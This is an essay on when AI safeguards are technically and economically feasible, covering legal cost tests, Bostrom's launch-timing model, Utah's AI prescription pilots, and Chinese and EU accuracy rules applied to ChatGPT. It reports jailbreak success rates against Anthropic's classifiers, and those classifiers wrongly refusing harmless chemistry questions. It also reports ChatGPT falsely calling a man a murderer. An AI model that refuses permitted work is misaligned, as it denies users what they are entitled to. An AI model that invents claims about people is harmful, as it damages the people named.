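Some AI safeguards have a more plausible technical route than others. On accuracy about people, developers are roughly where carmakers were in 1972. They have web search, name filters and models that can decline to answer, and a strict rule could make them combine and improve these. Removing one person's data cheaply from a finished model is more like the lead case, since researchers have several promising methods but none that does everything needed. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a large language model will never help someone make a weapon, so a deadline for that guarantee might slip year after year, as California's did. No law can force an invention that mathematics rules out, such as a risk tool that satisfies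 conflicting measures of fairness at once.

The Clean Air Act is a discouraging precedent for Russell's larger hope that strict rules will move developers away from language models. Congress had expected the industry to study new kinds of engine, but as the D.C. Circuit observed, carmakers had billions of dollars invested in the piston engine and worked mostly on cleaning its exhaust. AI companies have invested heavily in language models and would probably also try add-on fixes first. Such fixes would be enough to deal with wrong birthdays, but not with dangers that only a different design could remove.

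The threatened penalty must also be one that a government would really impose. Carmakers could be fairly confident that nobody would close their whole industry. A threat to ban all chatbots would be similarly hard to believe, but an AI regulator could more credibly threaten to withdraw one product or fine a company for each violation. The regulator should also avoid the problem that worried the judges in Ford's case. If it excuses every company because one has fallen behind, it puts the company that spent most on safety at a disadvantage. Charging late companies a fee while they are excused would reduce that unfairness.

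Regulators can easily grant delays, and the EU has already postponed some of the duties in its AI Act. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that laws often include such "escape hatches" in case compliance costs far more than expected. The 1970 Act had a narrow one: each company had to show that it had tried, an independent scientific body had to study the technology, and the extension lasted only a year. A similar rule for AI would require developers to open their models and research records to outside experts, because nobody could otherwise tell whether a company that missed the requirement had made a serious effort to meet it.

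The judges in 1973 could accept a delay while the cars stayed on sale because another year of slightly dirtier exhaust would do little damage. The same reasoning might justify giving a developer six months to reduce errors about birthdays. It would not justify releasing a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because wrongly allowing that release would do far more harm than wrongly blocking it.

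## Who bears the cost of a safeguard, and when is it too high?

Even when developers know how to build a safeguard, they may object that the resources would do more good elsewhere. Suppose a hospital has £1 million a year to spend either on having doctors recheck every scan that an AI system has cleared, which would save one life, or on screening more patients, which would save five. If a regulator insists on the recheck, four more people die than if the hospital had spent the money on screening. This resource objection is hard to dismiss because it is based on the same concern for people that motivates the safeguard. It also applies to computing power, performance and time.

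The objection depends on where the resources would otherwise go. A hospital with a fixed budget might move the money to screening, but a company that skips a safeguard can keep the money. The savings may also go to people who don't face the risk. If a chatbot company spends less on accuracy, its customers may pay lower prices, but the man the chatbot falsely calls a murderer gets nothing and may never have used it.

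### What some AI safeguards have cost

Anthropic has published figures for a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. These are programs that check what users ask its model Claude and what Claude answers, and block exchanges that could help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version reduced the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's protections from 86% to 4.4%. But it used so much computing power and refused so many harmless questions that, as Anthropic researchers acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it was less practical to deploy. Their new version costs much less:

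| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless questions wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| The same, per million harmless questions | 3,800 | 500 |

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A small program checks every exchange using numbers Claude already calculated while writing its answer, so this stage needs almost no extra computation. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger, more accurate classifier. Anthropic earlier tried a more thorough classifier without the first stage, and computing costs rose by 50%. A regulator who had exempted the company in 2025 because of the expense would have had little reason to renew the exemption a year later.

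The 2025 version burdened some users much more than the average. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the safeguard wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. A student doing chemistry homework would rarely have noticed the safeguard, but a research chemist might have had one question in four wrongly flagged. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so Anthropic could reduce the burden on chemists by spending more on computing.

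The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This safeguard lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. People who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers, so they bear some of that loss. The public still isn't fully protected, since the previous model scored only 33%. But Moonshot had few alternatives, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the company's filters.

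### Small companies and the EU's AI Act

The classifiers' computing cost rises with use, so a company with few users would pay little to run them, but legal paperwork costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

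The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, published a far higher figure the same year. It calculated that a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. That would be 40% of yearly profit for a business with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. Most of this was the cost of setting up a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had helped to produce the Commission's figures, replied that only a company without a quality management system would have to pay to set one up.

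Both estimates concern a draft of the law, and such forecasts are often wrong. But in both, a start-up with no procedures could pay far more, relative to its income, than an established medical device manufacturer. The final Act gives some relief by letting the smallest companies use simpler quality management and by reducing their fees for outside assessment.

Helping small companies meet safeguards is easier to defend than exempting them. If diagnostic software misses a patient's cancer, the harm is the same whether a start-up or a large company made it. If the public wants more small developers in the market, the government can subsidise their testing or provide shared tools, so that taxpayers fund the safeguards and patients don't face the added risk of an exemption.

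### Three legal tests

Courts have long had to decide when a safeguard costs too much, and they have used at least three tests.

The most familiar way to judge whether a safeguard is too burdensome is cost-benefit balancing. The American judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Under his formula, the owner should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause.

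English law has a stricter test for safety at work. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the family of a miner sued after an unsupported part of a mine road collapsed and killed him. The law required the employer to do whatever was "reasonably practicable", and the Board argued that propping up every road in every mine would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the particular risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if it shows that this burden far outweighs the risk, a "gross disproportion" between the two.

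The U.S. Supreme Court approved a still stricter test in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Cotton dust was giving textile workers a lung disease, and the manufacturers wanted the workplace regulator OSHA to show that the benefits of its dust limit justified the costs. The Court refused because Congress had told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", which the Court read as "capable of being done". Congress had therefore already weighed the costs against the benefits and put workers' health first. OSHA still had to consider whether the industry could afford the limit. American courts judge this for the industry as a whole, so a rule can be feasible even if it puts some companies out of business.

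To compare the tests, suppose that several companies sell software that writes prescriptions for hospitals. Together they earn £200 million a year, of which £40 million is profit. The software's errors kill five patients a year on average, and having pharmacists check every prescription would reduce that to one. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the value British officials use, then:

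- The yearly benefit of the check is 4 × £2 million = £8 million. Under cost-benefit balancing, the companies must pay for the check if it costs less than this.
- No court has fixed a number for "gross disproportion", though British nuclear regulators have discussed multiples from 2 to 10. With a multiple of 3, the companies must pay up to 3 × £8 million = £24 million.
- Under the feasibility test, they must pay whatever the industry can survive, whether or not the benefit is worth it.

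Whether the companies must pay then depends on both the test and the price:

| Yearly cost of the check | £6m | £16m | £30m | £300m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit balancing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gross disproportion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Feasibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the check cost £30 million, the industry would still make a profit of £10 million, although its weakest companies might close. At £300 million, the check would cost more than the companies earn, and they would not have to provide it under any of the three tests.

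The override view differs from all three tests in that last column. If the check is an ethical requirement, a company that cannot afford it must not sell the software. But whether it is a requirement depends partly on what would happen without the software. Suppose the software kills five patients a year, and doctors writing the prescriptions themselves would kill twenty. Withdrawing the software would then lead to fifteen more deaths a year. Adding the check would save four more lives a year, so it would be well worth having, but it would be hard to call it a condition of using the software at all.

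Cost-benefit balancing is most reasonable when the same people pay for a safeguard and benefit from it. Patients who would pay for the pharmacists through higher prices might sensibly decide that £16 million is too much for a small reduction in risk. Balancing is much less reasonable when a company saves the £16 million and somebody else dies. The gross disproportion test partly protects against this because it counts the victim's loss several times over and requires the company to prove its case. Stuart Russell wants AI developers to carry a similar burden of proof.

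For a catastrophe, the choice of test matters less. Russell's limit for extinction risk is one chance in 100 million a year, which averages out to 80 deaths a year. Even at that level, simple balancing would justify spending up to £160 million a year to remove the risk. At one chance in 10,000, the figure rises to £1.6 trillion. Nobody can measure such probabilities, yet the justified spending differs by a factor of 10,000 between these two.

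### The cost of waiting

Delay can be the most harmful part of a safeguard. If a new AI system would cure a fatal disease, more people die of that disease with every month of extra testing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this argument to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that such AI might learn to cure. Bostrom thinks developing it is like dangerous surgery for a heart patient who will die fairly soon without it, and that this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which Russell and others use.

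His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it.

1. The average person alive today has about 40 years left.
2. After a successful launch, medicine might reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
3. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, a person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years.
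4. This is more than 40 years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

So even a launch that would probably kill everyone could increase average life expectancy. The result depends heavily on the second step. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a maximum risk of 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Both limits are far higher than Russell's.

A choice between now and never also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers reduce the risk, which Bostrom models separately. In a simplified version, someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and another year of research would reduce that to 15%. The person's chance of surviving is 80% with a launch today and 83% (0.975 × 0.85) with a launch next year, so waiting is better. If a second year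 of research would reduce the risk only from 15% to 14%, waiting again would give a chance of 84% (0.975 × 0.86), which is worse than the 85% from launching after the first year.

In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high. The best delay is also longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. He often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or years before deploying it, because researchers can learn more from the finished system than from its predecessors. In one version, researchers test the system repeatedly and launch it when the results are good enough. This is closer to the override view than one might expect from the 97% figure, although Bostrom would accept far more risk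 at launch than Russell would.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. For instance, research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to accept another when they needed it. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy.

Some people can gain from an early launch while others gain from waiting. A healthy 20-year-old has a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year. In the example above, where another year would reduce the risk from 15% to 14%, waiting raises the 20-year-old's chance of survival from 85% to 0.9993 × 0.86 = 85.9%. Launching at a 15% risk is therefore best for the person with 40 years left but too early for the 20-year-old. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. Old, sick and poor people generally have the most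 to gain from an early launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed.

That argument assumes the worst-off people would receive the new medicine. Bostrom leaves aside most questions about how benefits would be shared, yet many poor people still lack drugs that rich countries have had for decades. If the treatments reached only rich people for the first thirty years, a poor 60-year-old would bear the full risk of the launch and probably die before benefiting. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison also chooses whether to have the operation, whereas a company launching superintelligence would decide for everyone.

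Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and he notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be worthwhile if those generations count. In the discussion under the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on LessWrong, an online forum, one objection was that ordinary people care not only about their own years of life but also about their children being happy and the world not ending. The reply was that a calculation of life-years can still be part of a more complete view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though at 58 he has limited time to wait himself.

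The argument that delay harms people is much weaker for most AI products, because few of them save lives. If a company delays its chatbot by six months to make it more accurate about people's birthdays, users lose some convenience. A developer who argues that patients will die during a delay should be able to say which patients the product would save.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

A regulator can reduce an expensive safeguard gradually instead of keeping it forever or dropping it at once. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health, a New York company, prescribes acne treatments. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the software chooses from a fixed set of creams and other topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne. A doctor checks the prescriptions as a safeguard, and the state will reduce these checks in three stages.

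ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. In the last stage, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, gives a slightly different account, in which two doctors approve each early prescription and the last stage uses a 10% monthly sample. It adds that a doctor would also review every case involving a side effect.

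Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the software and the doctors, and no serious harm to any patient to move to the next stage. The doctors' work in the early stages therefore protects patients and also produces the evidence for reducing that work later. But even if none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

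Checking a sample also lets some errors through. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them wrong, and a doctor checks a random 10%. The chance that the sample includes none of the ten errors is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Even when the doctor finds an error, the patient has already received the prescription.

The people who gain from this pilot are mostly the people who take the risk. Patients pay from $4.99 a month, don't have to wait for an appointment, and consent before they start. Some of them might otherwise get no treatment. Nolla gains too, since doctors' time is expensive, and so might patients with suspected skin cancer if dermatologists spend less time on acne. This is a much better case for relaxing a safeguard than one where a company saves money by endangering strangers.

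The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had objected to an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. In an April letter, the board told the state that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live, and asked it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and doses that need changing. Without that check, the board said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is "a controlled test" of whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from the rules.

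Whether Doctronic's software meets a state's target can depend on how the state measures agreement with doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the first five months, when doctors were still checking the software's work, the first doctor agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. In 97% of cases, either the first doctor or a second one thought the renewal appropriate. Under a 95% target like Nolla's, the software would fail by the first measure and pass by the second. The sample was small, and doctors often disagree with each other, so neither figure is enough to show whether the software is safe enough to work alone.

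Utah sets a higher standard where mistakes could be worse. A system from the company Legion also renews prescriptions, and it must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a doctor to review the system's first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy. If doctors agree with more than 98% of those, they can review the next 1,000 after the requests reach the pharmacy, and the state allows monthly sampling if agreement on these exceeds 99%. Doctronic's software would miss the 98% threshold by either measure, so under Legion's rules a doctor would still have to approve each renewal.

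## What happened when laws demanded accurate output from chatbots?

Utah wrote its accuracy targets into agreements with companies that expected to meet them. China and the European Union have demanded accuracy from chatbot makers who doubted they could deliver it. The Chinese government proposed the stricter rule in April 2023 and rewrote it within three months. The EU's rule is older than chatbots, and its wording has not changed, but regulators have hardly enforced it against chatbots.

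### China's draft and its replacement

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft required content from these systems to be "true and accurate", according to *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a translation published by Stanford University's DigiChina project. The draft also required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and it held them responsible for a chatbot's output as its producer.

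Stuart Russell told the World Economic Forum's podcast in 2023 that some people read the draft as a ban on large language models. He thought a company would in practice have to take its model off the market to avoid "violating the regulation every two seconds". A 2023 report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also warned that chatbot makers might never be able to satisfy the rule.

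Other parts of the draft were more lenient. When a user reported false content, the company had to filter it and retrain the model within three months to keep it from recurring. That deadline makes sense only if the drafters expected chatbots to make some false statements. Where no other law set a penalty, officials would start with warnings and orders to correct the problem. Only if the company refused or the case was grave would they suspend or close the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,450 to $14,500). So officials might have treated the rule as a duty to fix reported errors. But companies could not rely on this, since every false sentence broke the rule and officials would decide which cases were grave.

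Chinese companies and lawyers objected to the draft. They doubted whether anyone could guarantee the authenticity of training data that came from the open internet or from other AI systems, according to *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023). *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, also by Sun and Zeng, lists Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies whose comments apparently shaped the revision, along with research institutes linked to government bodies such as the industry ministry, which is partly responsible for promoting AI.

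The final rules took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces an English translation, and the main changes were these:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "shall be true and accurate" | "effective measures" to "increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content" |
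| Training data | Companies must ensure its accuracy | Companies must take effective measures to increase its accuracy |
| Forbidden content found in use | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove it, retrain the model and tell regulators, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension or closure, fines | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension |

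*Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions'* (Cai and Zhu, 2023) attributes the new wording to criticism of the phrase "true and accurate". Under the draft, a company would have been in breach if its chatbot said something false, but under the final rules it is in breach only if it does too little to prevent falsehoods. The measures must also suit the type of service, so a medical chatbot would presumably need stronger ones than a chatbot that writes jokes. Sun and Zeng note that by early September, eleven companies had reportedly been approved to offer their services to the public.

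Technical difficulty explains only part of this change. The final rules still forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity, although no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce such text either. The government may have expected political filters to work better than fact-checking, but it probably also cared more about politics than about accuracy. The Carnegie Endowment describes information control as a central goal of China's AI rules.

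### What European law requires

European law has required personal data to be accurate since 1995. The requirement is now in Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which also requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People have the right to ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from (Article 15), to have errors about them corrected (Article 16), and to have data erased in certain circumstances (Article 17). A company that breaks the accuracy rule risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

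The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people, while China's draft covered everything a chatbot might say, including answers about history and arithmetic. The European rule is therefore much easier to obey, because a chatbot can decline questions about private individuals.

The word "reasonable" also brings the GDPR closer to China's final rules than to the draft. A company could argue that it has met its duty once it has taken every reasonable step, even if some errors remain. Its opponents could answer that the word limits only the duty to fix errors, not the duty to have accurate data in the first place. Even on the company's reading, it would have to show that it had taken every reasonable step, not just that no perfect method exists.

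### Max Schrems's birthday

In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint in Austria over Max Schrems's birthday. The complaint involved several of these rights, because Schrems had asked OpenAI both to correct the date and to tell him what data it held about him. In response to the correction request, OpenAI offered only to block all information about him.

Schrems is well known for his court cases against Facebook, so that offer would have stopped ChatGPT from giving the public accurate information about his work because of one wrong date. But a private person whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime might want a complete block. Whether blocking is an adequate substitute for correction therefore depends partly on who is asking for it.

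OpenAI also failed to tell Schrems what data about him it had processed, where the data came from or who had received it, which noyb treated as a separate breach. OpenAI defended the errors by saying that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". But noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf pointed out that a company can keep records of its training data without a scientific discovery. noyb asked the Austrian regulator to investigate OpenAI, order it to answer the request and comply with the GDPR, and fine it.

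Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, had already complained to Poland's regulator in 2023 after ChatGPT invented details of his life. He too wanted to know what data OpenAI held about him and how the company had obtained it. Olejnik recalls that OpenAI at one point tried to comply by blocking output about him, which he called "an obvious misunderstanding". Blocking output stops other people from seeing false statements, but it doesn't tell the person what data the company has.

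### The taskforce rejects the excuse

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023. The taskforce reported on 24 May 2024, less than a month after noyb's complaint. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* quotes the report's statement that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". No other European authority in a dispute about chatbots has come as close to the view that ethical requirements should override technical feasibility.

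The taskforce also considered whether a company could simply warn users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (Varley, 2024) reports that the taskforce found such warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". It expected users to take the answers as facts anyway. The finding seems right, especially for false accusations, because the person harmed may never have used ChatGPT or agreed to put up with its mistakes.

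The taskforce's view that technical impossibility is no excuse rests partly on Article 25 of the GDPR. Under that article, a company must build in data protection both when it chooses how to process data and afterwards, so it can't choose a technology that makes correction impossible and then use that as an excuse. Russell makes much the same complaint about AI developers, and the taskforce's reasoning makes it a legal argument. But Article 25 also requires companies to consider "the state of the art" and the cost of implementation, so OpenAI could argue that nobody knew a better way to build a chatbot when it designed ChatGPT. A regulator might reply that OpenAI could still have limited what ChatGPT said about people.

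The taskforce presented its views as preliminary and as a "common denominator" among national regulators, who were still investigating. It wanted OpenAI to make people's rights easier to exercise, but its report did not rule against the company or order it to do anything. The report also left the practical problem of correction unsolved. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's observation that OpenAI steers people towards erasure when it finds correction infeasible.

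### Italy's restriction and fine

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, had acted more forcefully a year earlier. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered several changes. One required OpenAI to let people have false statements about them corrected, but the Garante accepted erasure instead if correction proved technically infeasible.

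Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) records that OpenAI responded to the restriction within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, letting people opt out of having their data used for training, and introducing age checks. The company already knew how to do all of these things. The Garante had made ChatGPT's return depend on changes it could expect within weeks, which did not include guaranteed accuracy.

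The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It had criticised ChatGPT's errors in 2023, but it did not fine OpenAI for inaccuracy. According to the court judgment on the fine, the Garante penalised OpenAI for using personal data in training without an established legal basis, giving people inadequate privacy information, and failing to check users' ages, report a data breach to the Garante, or run a public information campaign it had ordered. The fine therefore could not have settled whether technical difficulty excuses a false statement.

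The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 because the wrong regulator had imposed it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU answers mostly to the regulator of the country where that office is. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of the proceedings.

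The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before that date. The court disagreed, holding that a pending case must move to the new lead regulator unless the original regulator has already made a final decision. It didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. The day after the ruling, the Cross-Border Data Forum pointed out that the Garante could still appeal. It also noted that no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although those in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had begun investigations in 2023.

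### Complaints that ended up in Ireland

Individual complaints have moved to Dublin under the same rule. According to *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's timeline of Schrems's case, the Austrian regulator first tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024. OpenAI answered Schrems's request for data in June, but noyb thought the answer was incomplete. In September the Austrian regulator decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the case had reached a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It was still pending in December 2025, about 20 months after noyb filed it.

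noyb tried to keep its next complaint out of Ireland. In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of the man whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer. The chatbot had also written that he tried to kill his third son, that the two dead boys were aged 7 and 10, that someone found them in a pond, and that a court sentenced him to 21 years in prison. The man has never faced a criminal charge, but the story included his real home town and the right number of sons. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* quotes him as saying that what frightened him most was that somebody might believe it.

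When the man complained to OpenAI, it sent him a standard reply. noyb asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and make it delete the false output and retrain the model to produce accurate results about him. noyb directed the complaint only at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office employed mostly sales staff and did not control the model. The case still moved from Norway to Ireland, where the regulator was handling it by October 2026, according to Jansen and Meyerdierks.

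Ireland's Data Protection Commission has closed at least one other complaint against OpenAI without deciding whether the company broke the law. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of any of their data used in training. The person complained to the Dutch regulator in October 2023, and the case reached Ireland in April 2024. OpenAI explained that its training data wasn't indexed by person, so it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address but couldn't find every passage about somebody. A search for the person's email address found nothing. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training.

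The person had told OpenAI in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied, and OpenAI replied with its explanation. The regulator then asked the person to say if they did not accept the outcome. When it heard nothing more, it treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. The settlement helped with future models, but it gave the person no way to find out all the information about them that OpenAI had used. It also didn't establish whether a company may build a training set that it can't search properly.

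Ireland's regulator can act quickly. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop the social network X from using European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed the next month to stop permanently. Earlier that summer the regulator had persuaded Meta to pause similar plans. But X and Meta could comply without new technology, by not using certain data. Inaccurate output is a harder problem because a chatbot that answers questions about people will sometimes make mistakes, and the regulator has to decide how many errors are too many or which questions the chatbot must refuse.

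The Data Protection Commission also works with companies before they launch products. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Its chapters on AI cover topics such as transparency, the right to object and children, but none is devoted to accuracy. As of late 2026, no European regulator appears to have published a decision on whether ChatGPT's false statements break the accuracy rule.

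### Does a model contain personal data?

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and leaves the model with numbers, called weights, that describe how those fragments relate to each other, and that none of these numbers is information about a particular person. On this view, the GDPR's accuracy rules would not apply to the model itself, so companies would have a much easier duty. People could still demand access, correction or erasure for what users type into a chatbot and what it answers, but not for the model's weights.

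On this view, OpenAI has to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date for Schrems's birthday, which a filter can do, but doesn't have to find the date among billions of weights. The law would then require something feasible without a change to its wording.

A model can correctly give a famous person's birthday without looking it up, so it must retain that information in some form, even though a search of its weights would not reveal the date. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board rejected a general exemption for AI models, saying in an opinion requested by Ireland's regulator that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case, partly by considering how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model, including by asking it questions.

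By 2026 the debate had also extended to what chatbots produce. Jansen and Meyerdierks argued that a false statement an AI system invents about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a comic story in which a named mayor robs a bank on Mars, nobody learns anything about the mayor, and it would be silly for her to demand a correction. The Norwegian man's case is different because he asked ChatGPT who he was, and the answer read like a news report.

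The distinction is sensible, but some cases will be hard to classify. A reader who sees only a copied paragraph may take it for fact even though the user asked for fiction. A company might also claim that everything its chatbot writes is potentially fictional because a notice under the chat window warns of mistakes. The taskforce's answer about warnings applies here too, since users will probably believe a confidently worded biography despite the notice. A false statement cannot fall outside the GDPR just because it is false, since the right to correction would then have nothing to correct.

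### Rewriting a rule and not enforcing one

China changed its requirement for accurate chatbot output before any company had to obey it. The change was a real concession to developers, but the new rule's demands are clear. Regulators can still punish a company whose measures against false output are ineffective, without having to show that perfect accuracy is possible.

EU law still gives Schrems and the Norwegian man a claim to accuracy, which a regulator or court could yet uphold. Until one does, OpenAI largely decides what people who complain receive. The delay has therefore helped the company much as a feasibility clause would, but nobody has had to justify such a clause or check whether the company has made a proper effort.

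ChatGPT has since improved through web search and more precise blocking. Pressure from European regulators may have contributed, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make its answers more accurate. Under the override view, the law should keep a chatbot from discussing real people until its maker can meet the accuracy requirement. Neither legal system has tried this. Italy came closest, but it let ChatGPT return after about a month, while the chatbot was still producing made-up claims about people.

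## Which ethical red lines have governments adopted and enforced?

The GDPR covers chatbots only because they handle information about people. Since 2024 the EU has also had a law specifically about AI, the AI Act, which bans some uses. Several of these bans resemble red lines that a group of experts advising the European Commission considered in 2019 and then dropped.

### The expert group of 2019

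The European Commission asked 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Two of them were responsible for proposing red lines: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the pair held several workshops and drew up a list of things nobody in Europe should do with AI. The list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and running AI systems that hide that they are AI.

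According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document. The guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and they describe several of the same practices as "critical concerns". Metzinger had already told the European Parliament in March that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" (*AI at the service of society*, 2019). He still thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world, but in *Ethics washing made in Europe* he also called them a case of ethical whitewashing, by which he meant that companies debate ethics to delay or prevent laws.

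Half of the 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC blamed the deletion on Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta. In her public statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group, but she was not replying to Metzinger. The detailed accounts of the dispute therefore come from members who lost it. Industry was not behind every cut, as a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people, disappeared after the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group over it.

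The guidelines kept one strict rule, that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form when no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. This is a version of the view that ethical requirements should override technical feasibility, but following the guidelines was voluntary.

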